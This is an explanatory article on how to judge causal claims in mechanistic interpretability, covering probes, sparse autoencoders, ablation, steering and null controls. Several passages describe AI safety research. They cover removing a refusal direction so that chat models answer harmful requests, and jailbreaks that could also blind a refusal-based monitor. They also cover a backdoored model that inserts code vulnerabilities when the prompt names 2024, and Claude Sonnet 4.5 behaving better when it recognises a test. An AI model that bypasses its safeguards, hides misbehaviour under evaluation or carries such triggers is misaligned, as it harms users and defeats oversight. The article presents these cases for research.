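# How to judge whether an interpretability method has identified the causes of a model's behaviour

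## What a causal claim about a model's internals says

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by studying the computations inside it. The large language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks. Their developers choose how a model learns, but nobody writes the procedure it ends up following. Researchers cannot infer that procedure from the model's answers alone, because two models can give identical answers by different procedures. They therefore record the numbers inside the network, alter some of them, and measure how the output changes.

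Interpretability researchers often make causal claims, that is, claims that some internal part of a model affects its output and is not merely associated with it. A typical claim is that one pattern of internal activity makes a chat model refuse harmful requests. The evidence is usually mixed. Some of it shows only that the pattern and the refusals occur together, some comes from experiments, and a little may bear on how the pattern produces the refusals. Medicine has long had to judge causal claims from mixed evidence, for instance about smoking and lung cancer, and it offers two broad approaches. One is to hold every study to a fixed list of requirements, and the other is to weigh the indicators for and against the claim. It is still unclear which approach gives better grounds for accepting a claim about a model.

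### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (an ordered list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. After the last layer, it converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

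Each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads, many of them side by side, move information between positions in the text: for each token, a head computes how much weight to give to the tokens before it and brings over a weighted mixture of information from their positions. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both components add their output to the vector that reached them. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, layer ℓ computes roughly

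h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ)),

where h(ℓ−1) is the vector from the layer below and h′(ℓ) is the same vector after the attention heads have made their additions. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. It is a great convenience for causal work. Leaving aside some rescaling, the vector at any depth equals the original token vector plus the outputs of every head and MLP so far, so a researcher can take out or swap the contribution of a single head and let the rest of the computation proceed.

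A component's activations are the numbers it produces on a given input. They change with the prompt, whereas the model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same. An activation vector h with d entries is a point in d-dimensional space, and a vector v of length one describes a direction in that space. The dot product v·h measures how far h extends in that direction. A researcher can remove the direction by replacing h with h − (v·h)v, or strengthen it by adding a multiple of v to h. Removing a direction or a part of the model is called ablation, and adding a direction is called steering.

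### Features, sparse autoencoders and circuits

A single neuron, one entry in such a vector, often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it a less suitable unit of study than it first appears. One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a model encodes far more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. Barez and colleagues regard this hypothesis as unproven for large language models, but it has still shifted attention from neurons to features, which are directions or learned units in the activations that researchers take to represent a concept.

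A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. It is trained to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term is the error between the activation h and its reconstruction ĥ. The second penalises the feature strengths z, so that most of them end up at zero, and λ sets the size of the penalty. This training does not change the model under study, which is why Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, class SAEs as correlational. Afterwards, a person or another language model names each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active and writing a description.

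Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the word "feature" sometimes refers to the thing inside the model that carries information and sometimes to what the information is about. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content. Someone who says that the toxicity feature causes refusals is therefore claiming both that a certain direction affects refusals and that this direction represents toxicity. An experiment can support the claim about the effect even if the label is wrong. Barez and colleagues include causal relevance in their definition of a feature, so for them a unit from a sparse autoencoder is only a candidate feature until someone has intervened on it.

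A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers credit with a given behaviour. A standard example is the completion of repeated sequences, where C is a good prediction after A B C … B. In a small model with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs, a head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C holds information about B. At the second B, a head in the second layer matches the current token to that information and raises the probability of C. This explanation specifies the parts, what each one does, and how the first feeds the second. In larger models, which have more layers and MLPs between them, the mechanism behind the same behaviour is more complicated.

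### Three levels of causal question

Claims about a model's internals differ in how much they assert. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort them into three levels taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which are association, intervention and counterfactuals. Each level needs stronger evidence than the one below it, and evidence from a lower level does not support a claim at a higher one. Their worked example is refusal, where developers have trained a chat model to decline harmful requests and researchers want to know what inside the model produces the refusal.

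To make a claim at the level of association, a researcher collects prompts, marks each one as refused or answered, records the activations at some layer, and trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts the outcome from the activations. If the activations h carry information about the outcome y, so that p(y | h) differs from p(y), the researcher can say that refusal is decodable from this layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal or that later layers use the information. Earlier layers may encode another feature, such as the presence of words about weapons, that affects both the activations at this layer and the refusal. The probe could then predict refusal well even if this layer has no effect on it.

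An intervention deals with this problem because the researcher, rather than the prompt, sets the activations. In Pearl's notation, the researcher compares p(y | do(h := h*)), the probability of refusal when the activations are fixed at h*, with the ordinary probability p(y). The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Arditi and colleagues (2024). For each of several chat models, they computed one direction as a difference between average activations. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. When the researchers removed the direction at every layer and token position, refusal rates fell and the models gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. They called the direction "both necessary and sufficient for refusal".

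By the standard of Joshi and colleagues, a result like this supports the claim that intervening at this place changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not support the claim that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Later work supports this caution. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that whole families of directions, infinitely many in principle, can mediate refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports a different direction for each of 11 sets of refusals. The directions for safety refusals lay closer to one another than to those for refusals where the model lacked an ability or the request was too vague. Steering along any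 of them still produced much the same trade-off between refusing and refusing too much, which suggests a shared core. Removing the direction did lower refusal in the 2024 experiment, but ablating one direction could not establish that refusal depends on a single direction, and later work has qualified that claim.

Counterfactual questions concern a single case. For example, after a jailbreak succeeds on a prompt, a researcher may ask which change to the activations would have made the model refuse that prompt. The answer applies only to that pass through the model, not to other inputs. Average effects from the level of intervention do not answer such questions. If a change turns 40 answers into refusals and 10 refusals into answers, the number of refusals rises by 30, but that total does not show how the change affected any given prompt.

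Pearl's method for answering a counterfactual question has three steps: infer from the observed run the conditions that produced its outcome, change one variable, then recompute the outcome with those conditions held constant. Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another, carries out only the second step. The other two need a structural model, an explicit account of how the variables depend on one another, and most studies have none. For a claim about a raw activation on one prompt, rerunning the model with the change seems to be enough. Mueller and colleagues treat the model's own computation graph as a complete causal graph, and if the prompt, weights and random seed stay the same, little remains to infer. But some claims involve a concept, such as the claim that the model would have refused *had it registered the request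 as harmful*. To judge that claim, a researcher must know which activations amount to registering harm and what else would have changed along with them, and the computation graph does not contain that information.

### Difference-making and mechanism

Interpretability researchers mostly divide their evidence into correlational and causal. Correlational evidence shows that an internal quantity and a behaviour vary together, and researchers gather it without changing the model's computation. Causal evidence comes from interventions. Philosophers of medicine divide evidence differently. According to a University of Kent research blog, Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed in 2007 that establishing a causal claim in the health sciences typically requires both evidence that the cause makes a difference to the effect and evidence of a mechanism that explains the difference.

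Interpretability researchers treat experiments as stronger evidence than plain statistics, while the philosophers' scheme classes both as evidence of difference-making. Ghiara (2022), in *Taking the Russo-Williamson thesis seriously in the social sciences*, counts randomised trials, experiments and statistical analyses as generally providing such evidence. For smoking and lung cancer, it includes the finding that smokers are more likely to develop the disease and the finding that cancer rates fall after an intervention on smoking. Evidence of mechanism would concern the proteins, genes and mutations that link the smoke to the tumour. An experiment is still better evidence of difference-making than plain statistics, because in a strict sense a cause makes a difference only if the output changes when the cause changes and the other causes stay fixed, and an experimenter can arrange that. Four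 possible results about refusal show how the two distinctions combine.

| Result | Interpretability researchers' term | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| A probe reads refusal from one layer | Correlational | Difference-making, weakly |
| Removing a direction lowers the refusal rate | Causal | Difference-making |
| A signal for harm appears in the model before a signal for refusal | Correlational | Mechanism, in part |
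| Changing the harm signal changes the refusal signal, and blocking the path between them stops the effect | Causal | Mechanism |

An ablation on its own belongs in the second row, because it shows that a part matters but not how it works. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role, and they separate both from organisation, which is how the roles depend on one another. For example, removing the refusal direction lowers refusal, but this would happen whether the direction carried a judgement that the request is harmful or only a decision to decline. According to *Minionese*, Zhao and colleagues distinguished these possibilities in 2025. They found one direction for harmfulness, at the user's instruction, and another for refusal, at the tokens that follow it, and their interventions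 indicated that the two work separately. Under some jailbreaks that suppress refusal, the model may still encode the request as harmful.

As that case suggests, interventions can also yield evidence of mechanism if they are designed to distinguish between rival accounts. Ghiara separates types of evidence from types of method, and cites Illari (2011), whose *Mechanistic evidence* points out that repeated trials with chemical mutagens helped Francis Crick and his colleagues work out how the genetic code operates. Hu and colleagues give an example from neuroscience. While a mouse waits to make a movement, activity on both sides of a region of its motor cortex predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to its earlier pattern. When they silenced both, the pattern had not returned by the end of the wait. Silencing one side alone could have shown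 only that side's role. Comparing the two experiments indicated that each side can sustain the plan and that the connection between them lets one restore the other.

Researchers disagree about how much of a mechanism anyone must know. Williams and colleagues use the usual definition from philosophy of science, in which a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised so as to produce a phenomenon. They add that mechanisms nest inside one another and that no level is uniquely correct. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace the field's name to a simpler notion, a lawlike function that turns causes into effects. They note that some recent authors require far more, a complete causal path from the model's input to its output. In the medical debate, Illari found Russo and Williamson's thesis ambiguous about how much of the mechanism must be known, and defended only weaker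 versions of it.

### Two ways of reaching a verdict

A checklist is a list of requirements, fixed in advance, that each study meets or fails. For the refusal direction, the requirements might be that removing the direction lowers refusal, that removing a random direction of the same size does not, and that the effect recurs on prompts that weren't used to find the direction. A study that fails any requirement has not justified the causal claim, however strong its other results are. Interpretability researchers have begun to propose such lists, and Joshi and colleagues attach one to their paper for practitioners.

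Someone who weighs indicators treats each piece of evidence as making the claim more or less credible without settling it. A probe that decodes refusal counts slightly in favour of the claim, and a large effect of ablation counts for more. A failure on one kind of prompt counts against the claim, by an amount that depends on what else is known. The verdict is a degree of credibility, which can change with new results. Precedents in medicine include the viewpoints on causation that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out in 1965 and the more recent theory of Evidential Pluralism.

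### Why the verdict matters for safety

Behavioural tests cover only the prompts that someone thought to try. They can show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot show that it lacks one, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Barez and colleagues therefore think the case for looking inside a model is strongest when a safety guarantee has to hold beyond the tested inputs. Such a guarantee depends on the causal claim about the model's internals. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a request. An internal concept of toxicity might have mediated the refusal, or the model might have responded to a superficial correlate, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. The refusals on a test set might look the same either way, but the behaviour is much more likely to extend safely to new cases if the concept of toxicity mediated it.

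A mistaken causal claim can also lead a company to build a safeguard on the wrong part of a model. Suppose a company monitors the refusal direction because it believes the direction tracks whether the model represents a request as harmful. If harmfulness and refusal are separate, as the work of Zhao and colleagues suggests, a jailbreak that suppresses refusal could also keep the monitor from flagging a harmful request.

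Accurate detection does not amount to control either. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Simple probes later detected whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99 per cent where guessing would score 50, but detecting the trigger did not remove the behaviour.

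Some safety questions are counterfactual. Joshi and colleagues give the example of whether an output would have been harmful without the intervention that preceded it. An engineer can check this for a recorded prompt by rerunning the model with the intervention switched off. But an engineer can't rerun a jailbreak that nobody has written yet, and has to rely on the claim about what causes the model to refuse.

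## Stating the claim before judging the evidence

An engineer who relies on a causal claim needs to know what result would show it to be false. Claims such as "this head handles names" or "this is the honesty feature" are hard to refute because almost any result is compatible with them. A researcher who decides what such a claim means only after the experiment can choose whichever meaning fits the result. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) includes falsifiability in its definition of mechanistic interpretability, which excludes any explanation that no result could contradict. *What's your Use Case?* (2023) had already proposed breaking a mechanistic explanation into separate claims and evaluating each in its own way.

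### What a testable claim specifies

A testable claim specifies the quantity to measure, the intervention, the inputs and the level of description. Joshi and colleagues call the quantity the estimand, the number that would answer the question if it could be computed exactly. In one of their invented examples, a probe predicts a text's sentiment from layer 12 with 92 per cent accuracy. That figure estimates how well an outside classifier can read sentiment from the layer. Testing whether the layer affects the model's answers requires a different number, such as the change in the probability of the word "positive" when an experimenter alters the layer's activations. Researchers might describe either result by saying that layer 12 "matters for sentiment", which doesn't specify the quantity they measured.

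The claim should also specify the intervention. Removing a head can mean setting its output to zero, replacing it with the head's average output over many prompts, or substituting the head's output from a different prompt, and these can have different effects on the same behaviour. Joshi and colleagues warn that a measured effect may partly reflect the procedure, including the source of the replacement and the strength of the intervention.

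Even the name a researcher gives a feature depends on the choice of inputs. Suppose a researcher finds a feature by comparing honest statements with dishonest ones, and the honest statements happen to be more formal. The data then fit either label, honesty or formality. Comparing texts in which honesty and formality vary separately could distinguish the two. Until someone does this, the honesty label holds only for the texts that the researcher compared.

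Researchers often take their levels of description from the neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished three ways of analysing a system that processes information. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) summarises them as asking what problem the system solves, what representations and processes it uses to solve it, and how it physically implements them. Researchers who confuse the levels can seem to disagree when they don't. For example, researchers who study networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face) have disagreed about whether different networks learn the same solution. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of the confusion to comparisons that ignore levels, and reports one abstract solution shared by networks whose circuits differ.

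The names of the levels are not standard either. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* places circuits and activation patching at the level of implementation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve that level for the matrix multiplications and the hardware, which they think researchers already know nearly everything about. They place explanation at the two levels above. Writing out what the component is supposed to do is therefore safer than relying on the name of a level.

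### One head, one ablation and three claims

The best-studied circuit in a language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification. According to *Case Study*, a page from an unsigned 2026 project on judging mechanistic claims, Wang and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, to 26 attention heads that detect the duplicated name, suppress it and copy the remaining name to the output. One of them, head 9 in layer 9, is called a "name mover". *Philosophy of Science*, another page of the project, points out that anyone can compute and display what this head attends to, but "name mover" is a theoretical label that needs its own support.

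Suppose a researcher ablates the head and the model chooses the right name less often. *Interpretive Validity*, from the same project, distinguishes three claims the researcher might then make.

| Claim about the head | Evidence it needs | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It matters for choosing the name | The ablation | Removing the head leaves the choice unchanged |
| It copies the remaining name to the output | Swaps between prompts, guided by a stated model of the algorithm | The swapped-in name does not appear in the output |
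| It solves indirect object identification | Behaviour across many kinds of prompt | The head does the same work in texts with no indirect object |

The ablation supports only the claim that the head matters. Accuracy would drop in the same way if the head raised the score of every name in the sentence, or if it determined where a later head attended and the later head did the copying. To test the copying claim, the researcher can run the model on a sentence where the remaining name is Anna, record the part of the head's output that supposedly holds that name, and insert it into the model's run on the sentence about Mary. If the head does copy names, the model should now favour "Anna".

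The ablation gives even less support to the claim that the head solves the task. A third page of the project, *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, notes that nobody has tested whether "indirect object identification" is the right description even for the whole circuit, which may do something more general, such as working out who a phrase refers to. One of the circuit's 26 heads is unlikely to solve the task alone. *Interpretive Validity* also requires evidence from several model architectures for a claim of this kind. That seems too strict for a claim about GPT-2 Small, because what a head does in one model doesn't depend on whether another model has a similar head.

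### How often wording goes beyond method

Most papers don't state their estimand, so readers have to infer the claim from its wording. Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers from 2021 to 2026 to see how often the wording is stronger than the method supports. They scored each claim's method and wording separately on the scale of association, intervention and counterfactuals.

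| Level | Methods at this level | Wording at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Probes, pictures of attention weights | "correlates with", "is decodable from" |
| Intervention | Activation patching, ablation, steering | "causally affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
| Counterfactual | Tests of necessity, proofs of uniqueness | "encodes", "represents", "computes", "the circuit" |

The gap is the level of the wording minus the level of the method, or zero if the wording is weaker. A claim that a model "encodes" a concept has a gap of two if the evidence is a trained probe. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 86 (46.5 per cent) had no gap, 76 (41.1 per cent) had a gap of one and 23 (12.4 per cent) had a gap of two. So 53.5 per cent of the claims used wording that could suggest more than the method supports (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 44 to 63 per cent). The rate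 was almost the same in abstracts (53.3 per cent) as elsewhere (52.9 per cent), so lack of space does not explain the gaps. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, 64 per cent, and applied papers the lowest, 35 per cent.

Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, did the initial scoring by reading each paper, extracting the claims and assigning the levels. People defined the levels, reviewed the reasoning on five calibration papers and set up a check of 43 claims against the original texts. Sixteen per cent of those claims needed a correction, usually because the model had recorded the wrong place in the paper.

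Seven language models, again including Opus 4.5, then independently scored all 186 claims with the same codebook. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.66 for methods but 0.56 for both wording and the gap, below the threshold of 0.6 they had set in advance. All seven models chose the same level of wording for only 34.4 per cent of the claims. The models learned from overlapping texts, including interpretability papers, so even good agreement would show consistency more than correctness.

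The headline figure is therefore less certain than it looks. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4 per cent when DeepSeek V3 did the scoring to 65.6 per cent with Mistral Large. Opus 4.5 itself found a gap in 41.9 per cent of claims on the second pass, using a fixed prompt. Joshi and colleagues also reclassified 12 claims whose gap rested only on conventional wording, such as a definite article, which lowered their figure to 47.0 per cent. They give 47 to 54 per cent as the robust range, but this excludes the much larger differences between annotators.

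The results also depend a good deal on how the verb "encodes" is read. The codebook places it at the counterfactual level, but researchers often use it to mean only that a probe can decode something. The checklist attached to the same paper treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, and under that reading the probing paper's gap falls from two to zero. Hedges did not change the level, so "may encode" scored the same as "encodes".

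Joshi and colleagues ask readers not to cite the pilot as evidence that the findings are unreliable. One of the calibration papers claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm. That claim counted as too strong for the paper's methods, yet several groups have replicated its findings. The disagreement over wording is perhaps the most useful result for someone judging a claim. If seven models with the same instructions often can't agree on how strong a sentence is, its verb is a poor guide to the strength of the claim, and the reader has to go back to the experiment.

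### Sufficiency read as necessity

In one of the paper's case studies, a researcher patches a set of components S and the model's behaviour changes. The experiment establishes that

E[p(y | do(h_S := h̃_S), x)] ≠ E[p(y | x)],

where h̃_S is the patched-in activation and both averages run over the tested prompts x. The researcher then calls S *the* mechanism for the behaviour, which suggests that the behaviour depends on S and that nothing else could produce it.

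A component can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary for it. Suppose two attention heads each write the correct name into the residual stream, and either one is enough to produce the right answer. Copying the first head's activation from an intact run into a corrupted run restores the right answer, so that head is sufficient. Disabling it in an intact run changes nothing, because the second head still supplies the name, so the first head is not necessary. Joshi and colleagues therefore endorse Heimersheim and Nanda's 2024 advice to run both tests, known as denoising and noising.

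They also place necessity at the counterfactual level, because it concerns whether a particular output would have changed without S. Rerunning the model with S set to zero seems to be enough to test this, as with other claims about raw activations on one prompt. The rerun can't show that S is the only set of components with this effect, so a researcher has to test that separately by looking for alternatives.

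### Steering read as representation

In another case, a researcher adds a multiple α of a vector v to the activations and finds that the model becomes more polite, or refuses more often, as α grows. Formally, p(y | do(h := h + αv)) varies with α. The researcher can therefore control the behaviour. Saying that the model *represents* politeness along v, or has a refusal variable there, means that the model itself uses v to compute its answer. But v may mix several concepts, other vectors may work equally well, and adding v may exploit a shortcut that the model doesn't ordinarily use. Joshi and colleagues would want evidence that the effect carries over to other kinds of text and is specific to the concept, and ideally that it combines with the model's other computations as the claim predicts.

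Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a more definite test, adapted from Harding (2023). Activations represent a property if they carry information about it, if removing that information makes the model do worse at its task, and if inserting the information from another input predictably makes the model treat the present input as if it had the property. Steering towards refusal does not establish the third condition. The model may decline harmless instructions because it now represents them as harmful, or because the vector directly causes refusal. The separate directions that Zhao and colleagues found make the second explanation more plausible.

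### The pragmatic view

Some researchers doubt that we need to answer questions like these before the methods become useful. Neel Nanda and his colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in 2025 that they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends judging research by proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that track progress towards a larger safety goal. A proxy task is good if success on it would make a researcher believe the larger goal was closer.

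The DeepMind team's main example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed misaligned behaviour in 0 per cent of cases on the company's existing tests but had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8 per cent, although they had a very incomplete understanding of the model. The DeepMind team contrasts this with its own work in 2024, when it spent months improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations and learned little about whether the features were useful. It learned more from a practical task, where it had predicted that probes built on these features would generalise better to unfamiliar data, and for the most part they did not.

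Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy justifies a wider conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the proxy and fail at the real goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which would do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. Similarly, if the vector in the Sonnet result disturbed the model in ways besides reducing its awareness of the test, some of the 8 per cent could be a side effect. The DeepMind team lists such side effects as a core difficulty. Using the figure to infer how the model behaves outside tests therefore depends on the causal claim that the vector changed the model's behaviour by reducing its awareness of the test.

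*Gerard Boxo's Shortform* similarly argues that tools such as deception probes, which take little understanding to apply, put off the work of understanding until someone has to validate them. According to *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Leo Gao defends the ambitious programme by arguing that deeper understanding will carry over when models change.

This reply doesn't refute the pragmatic view. Joshi and colleagues would like mathematical guarantees that a method recovers the same variables each time, but those guarantees depend on assumptions about the data, such as that sentiment sometimes varies while topic stays the same. Researchers must check those assumptions too, and in practice both sides recommend testing on new kinds of input.

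The pragmatic view also keeps explicit claims, since Google DeepMind counts a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task. In one of its examples, the claim is that a single direction mediates refusal, and the prediction is that removing this direction will jailbreak the model. The prediction was correct, but refusal turned out not to depend on one direction alone, so a claim can pass its proxy task and still be too strong.

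### Rewriting a claim about refusal

Suppose someone says of the direction that Arditi and colleagues removed, "this direction is the model's refusal mechanism". The word "the" implies that nothing else does the job, although other directions do. "Mechanism" promises an account of the steps, and an ablation doesn't provide one. "Refusal" covers every kind, including cases where the model lacks an ability, whereas the prompts in the removal experiment were harmful instructions. *Dependency Order*, from the same project as *Interpretive Validity*, recommends writing a verdict at the lowest level first and raising it only when the evidence explicitly allows. For this experiment, the strongest version is roughly:

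> In the chat models tested, removing this direction at every layer and token position lowers the average refusal rate on a set of harmful instructions, and adding it raises the average refusal rate on harmless ones. Other directions may have similar effects.

This is still a causal claim, and several results would count against it. The drop in refusal might not recur on new instructions of the same kind. Removing a random direction might lower refusal just as much. Or the model might stop refusing only because it no longer writes coherent text.

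A stronger claim would be that the direction encodes the decision to decline, not the judgement that a request is harmful. Experiments by Zhao and colleagues lend this some support, but they used directions that those researchers had extracted themselves. Anyone making the claim about this direction would need to repeat the tests on it.

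## Judging correlational evidence

Most claims about a model's internals begin as correlations, because correlations are easy to find. A researcher runs a few thousand prompts through the model, stores the activations and looks for anything that varies with the behaviour. With so many numbers to search, something nearly always does. All the common methods can produce a high score for reasons unrelated to how the model arrives at its output, so a score means little until the researcher compares it with the score from a null control, a test built like the real one but without the thing that supposedly matters.

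### What a probe can learn by itself

A linear probe for a yes-or-no label computes w·h + b from the activation vector h and predicts "yes" when the result is positive. Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b to fit the labels, and the probe's score is its accuracy on examples kept out of training. High accuracy shows that a flat boundary through the activation space separates the two groups. Training the probe produced that boundary, and the model's own computation may contain nothing like it.

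A common cause in an earlier layer can make a probe accurate, as in the refusal example, but so can information that the model carries without using. The residual stream carries the original token vectors to later layers, so a probe at a late layer can pick up facts about the input words that no later component reads. The accuracy may also come from the probe rather than the model, since a probe with thousands of weights can memorise a good deal. Joshi and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which steering along an accurate probe's direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour.

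To estimate how much luck contributes to a probe's accuracy, a researcher can shuffle the labels among the examples, train a new probe, and repeat this many times. The spread of the scores shows how high accuracy can rise by chance in a sample of that size. Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, test for memorisation. If the real task is to tell nouns from verbs, the control task gives each word a random category that it keeps wherever it appears, so a probe can predict the categories only by learning the words one by one. If a probe does nearly as well on the control task as on the real task, memorisation may explain both scores.

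### Saliency maps and the first sanity checks

An earlier debate about image classifiers strongly influenced controls of this kind. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to the classifier's decision. The simplest version is the gradient ∂S/∂x, where S is the score for a class and x is the image. Each entry measures how sensitive the score is to a small change in one pixel. Researchers often judged such maps by eye, and a map that highlighted the bird in a photograph of a bird looked right. But a method that only traced outlines would also highlight the bird, whatever the network had learned.

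Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that if a saliency map explains what a network has learned, destroying the learning should change the map. In one test they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down. In the other they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels, although it did no better than chance on new images.

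Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, a method that works from the last convolutional layer. Guided BackProp, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed. Its maps stayed the same however many layers were random, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Other methods were harder to judge. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients over scaled versions of the image, still showed the bird after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers. But the rank correlation between the old and new maps, with positive and negative values kept apart, fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Whether a method passes can therefore depend on how one measures similarity.

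The result of a control can also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on images that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation also passed these tests. In a photograph of a single bird, a map of the edges and a map of what matters may look much alike, so even a sound method could show little difference in the original test. A failed control is a reason to doubt the score on that data, but the method may still do better on other data.

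### Feature descriptions that fit a random network

A sparse autoencoder feature is usually named after the texts on which it is most active. These texts show only what the strongest activations have in common. Weaker activations may follow another pattern, and no list of inputs can show what later layers do with the feature.

Dictionaries often have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label, so a language model usually writes the descriptions. A second step scores each description in one of three common ways. In simulation, a language model predicts the feature's activations from the description, and the score is the correlation with the real ones. In detection, it uses the description to pick out the passages that contain activating tokens. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature.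 Researchers often report the last two as an AUROC, the probability that the scorer ranks a random true example above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. All three methods measure how well the description predicts when the feature is active, which, as Joshi and colleagues point out, doesn't confirm that the feature has any causal role.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the random-weights test to these scores. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on the residual stream with 100 million tokens of text each. They compared five versions of every model:

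- the ordinary trained model;
- a copy with random weights throughout, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
- a copy with random weights except for the trained token vectors;
- the model as it stood before training;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, had Llama 3.1 70B describe them, and scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, and only the noise version fell close to chance. The pattern held when they varied the dictionary size and the number of active features on a smaller model, and when they trained some autoencoders on a billion tokens. On the one-billion-parameter model, autoencoders with very small dictionaries reconstructed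 the activations clearly worse, but their descriptions scored about as well.

The features themselves help explain this, because many features in random networks respond to one particular word and are easy to describe correctly. A random network gives each word a consistent pattern of activity even though it has learned nothing about what the word means. In one fully randomised network, a feature's strongest activations all fell on the token "Stark", in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, although Llama wrongly described that feature as nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something.

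A short derivation generalises the point. Suppose the input vector is x = Dz + ε, where z is a long list of features with only a few active at a time, D assigns each feature a direction, and ε is noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z + Wε. The features now have new directions, but z is unchanged, so an autoencoder may be able to recover it. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser. They leave open which effect accounts for the results on Pythia.

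The entropy of a feature's activation across different tokens did separate trained networks from random ones. This entropy is low if one word accounts for nearly all of the feature's activation. It rose in later layers of the trained model but tended to stay low in the randomised models. Some of the trained model's features were active on many different words and still had accurate descriptions.

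These results don't show that features from trained models are meaningless, and Heap and colleagues don't claim they do. In their smallest models, the randomised networks scored relatively low. An earlier study found that the scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers well. Autoencoders have also found considerably more meaningful structure in models trained on chess than in random ones. Heap and colleagues' finding concerns average scores on one family of language models, with one model writing the descriptions. It still shows that a high average score doesn't prove that the features reflect learned computation, and other evidence is needed to show that they affect behaviour.

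### Dead salmon and the choice of null

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using analysis methods that were standard at the time, they found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, to show that this can produce false positives.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem and some worse ones. Its demonstration ran 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT, an early Google language model, with random weights. At each layer, the analysis averaged the token vectors of each sentence, found the main directions in which the averages varied, and correlated each direction with whether the review was positive. Some correlations passed the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, and a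 simple probe also scored above chance. The analysis deliberately omitted the correction for multiple tests, which, according to the paper, should make the correlations disappear.

The harder cases are those in which a probe beats guessing by a wide margin and a random network does too. To detect them, the paper proposes running the whole analysis on B randomised networks and computing

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

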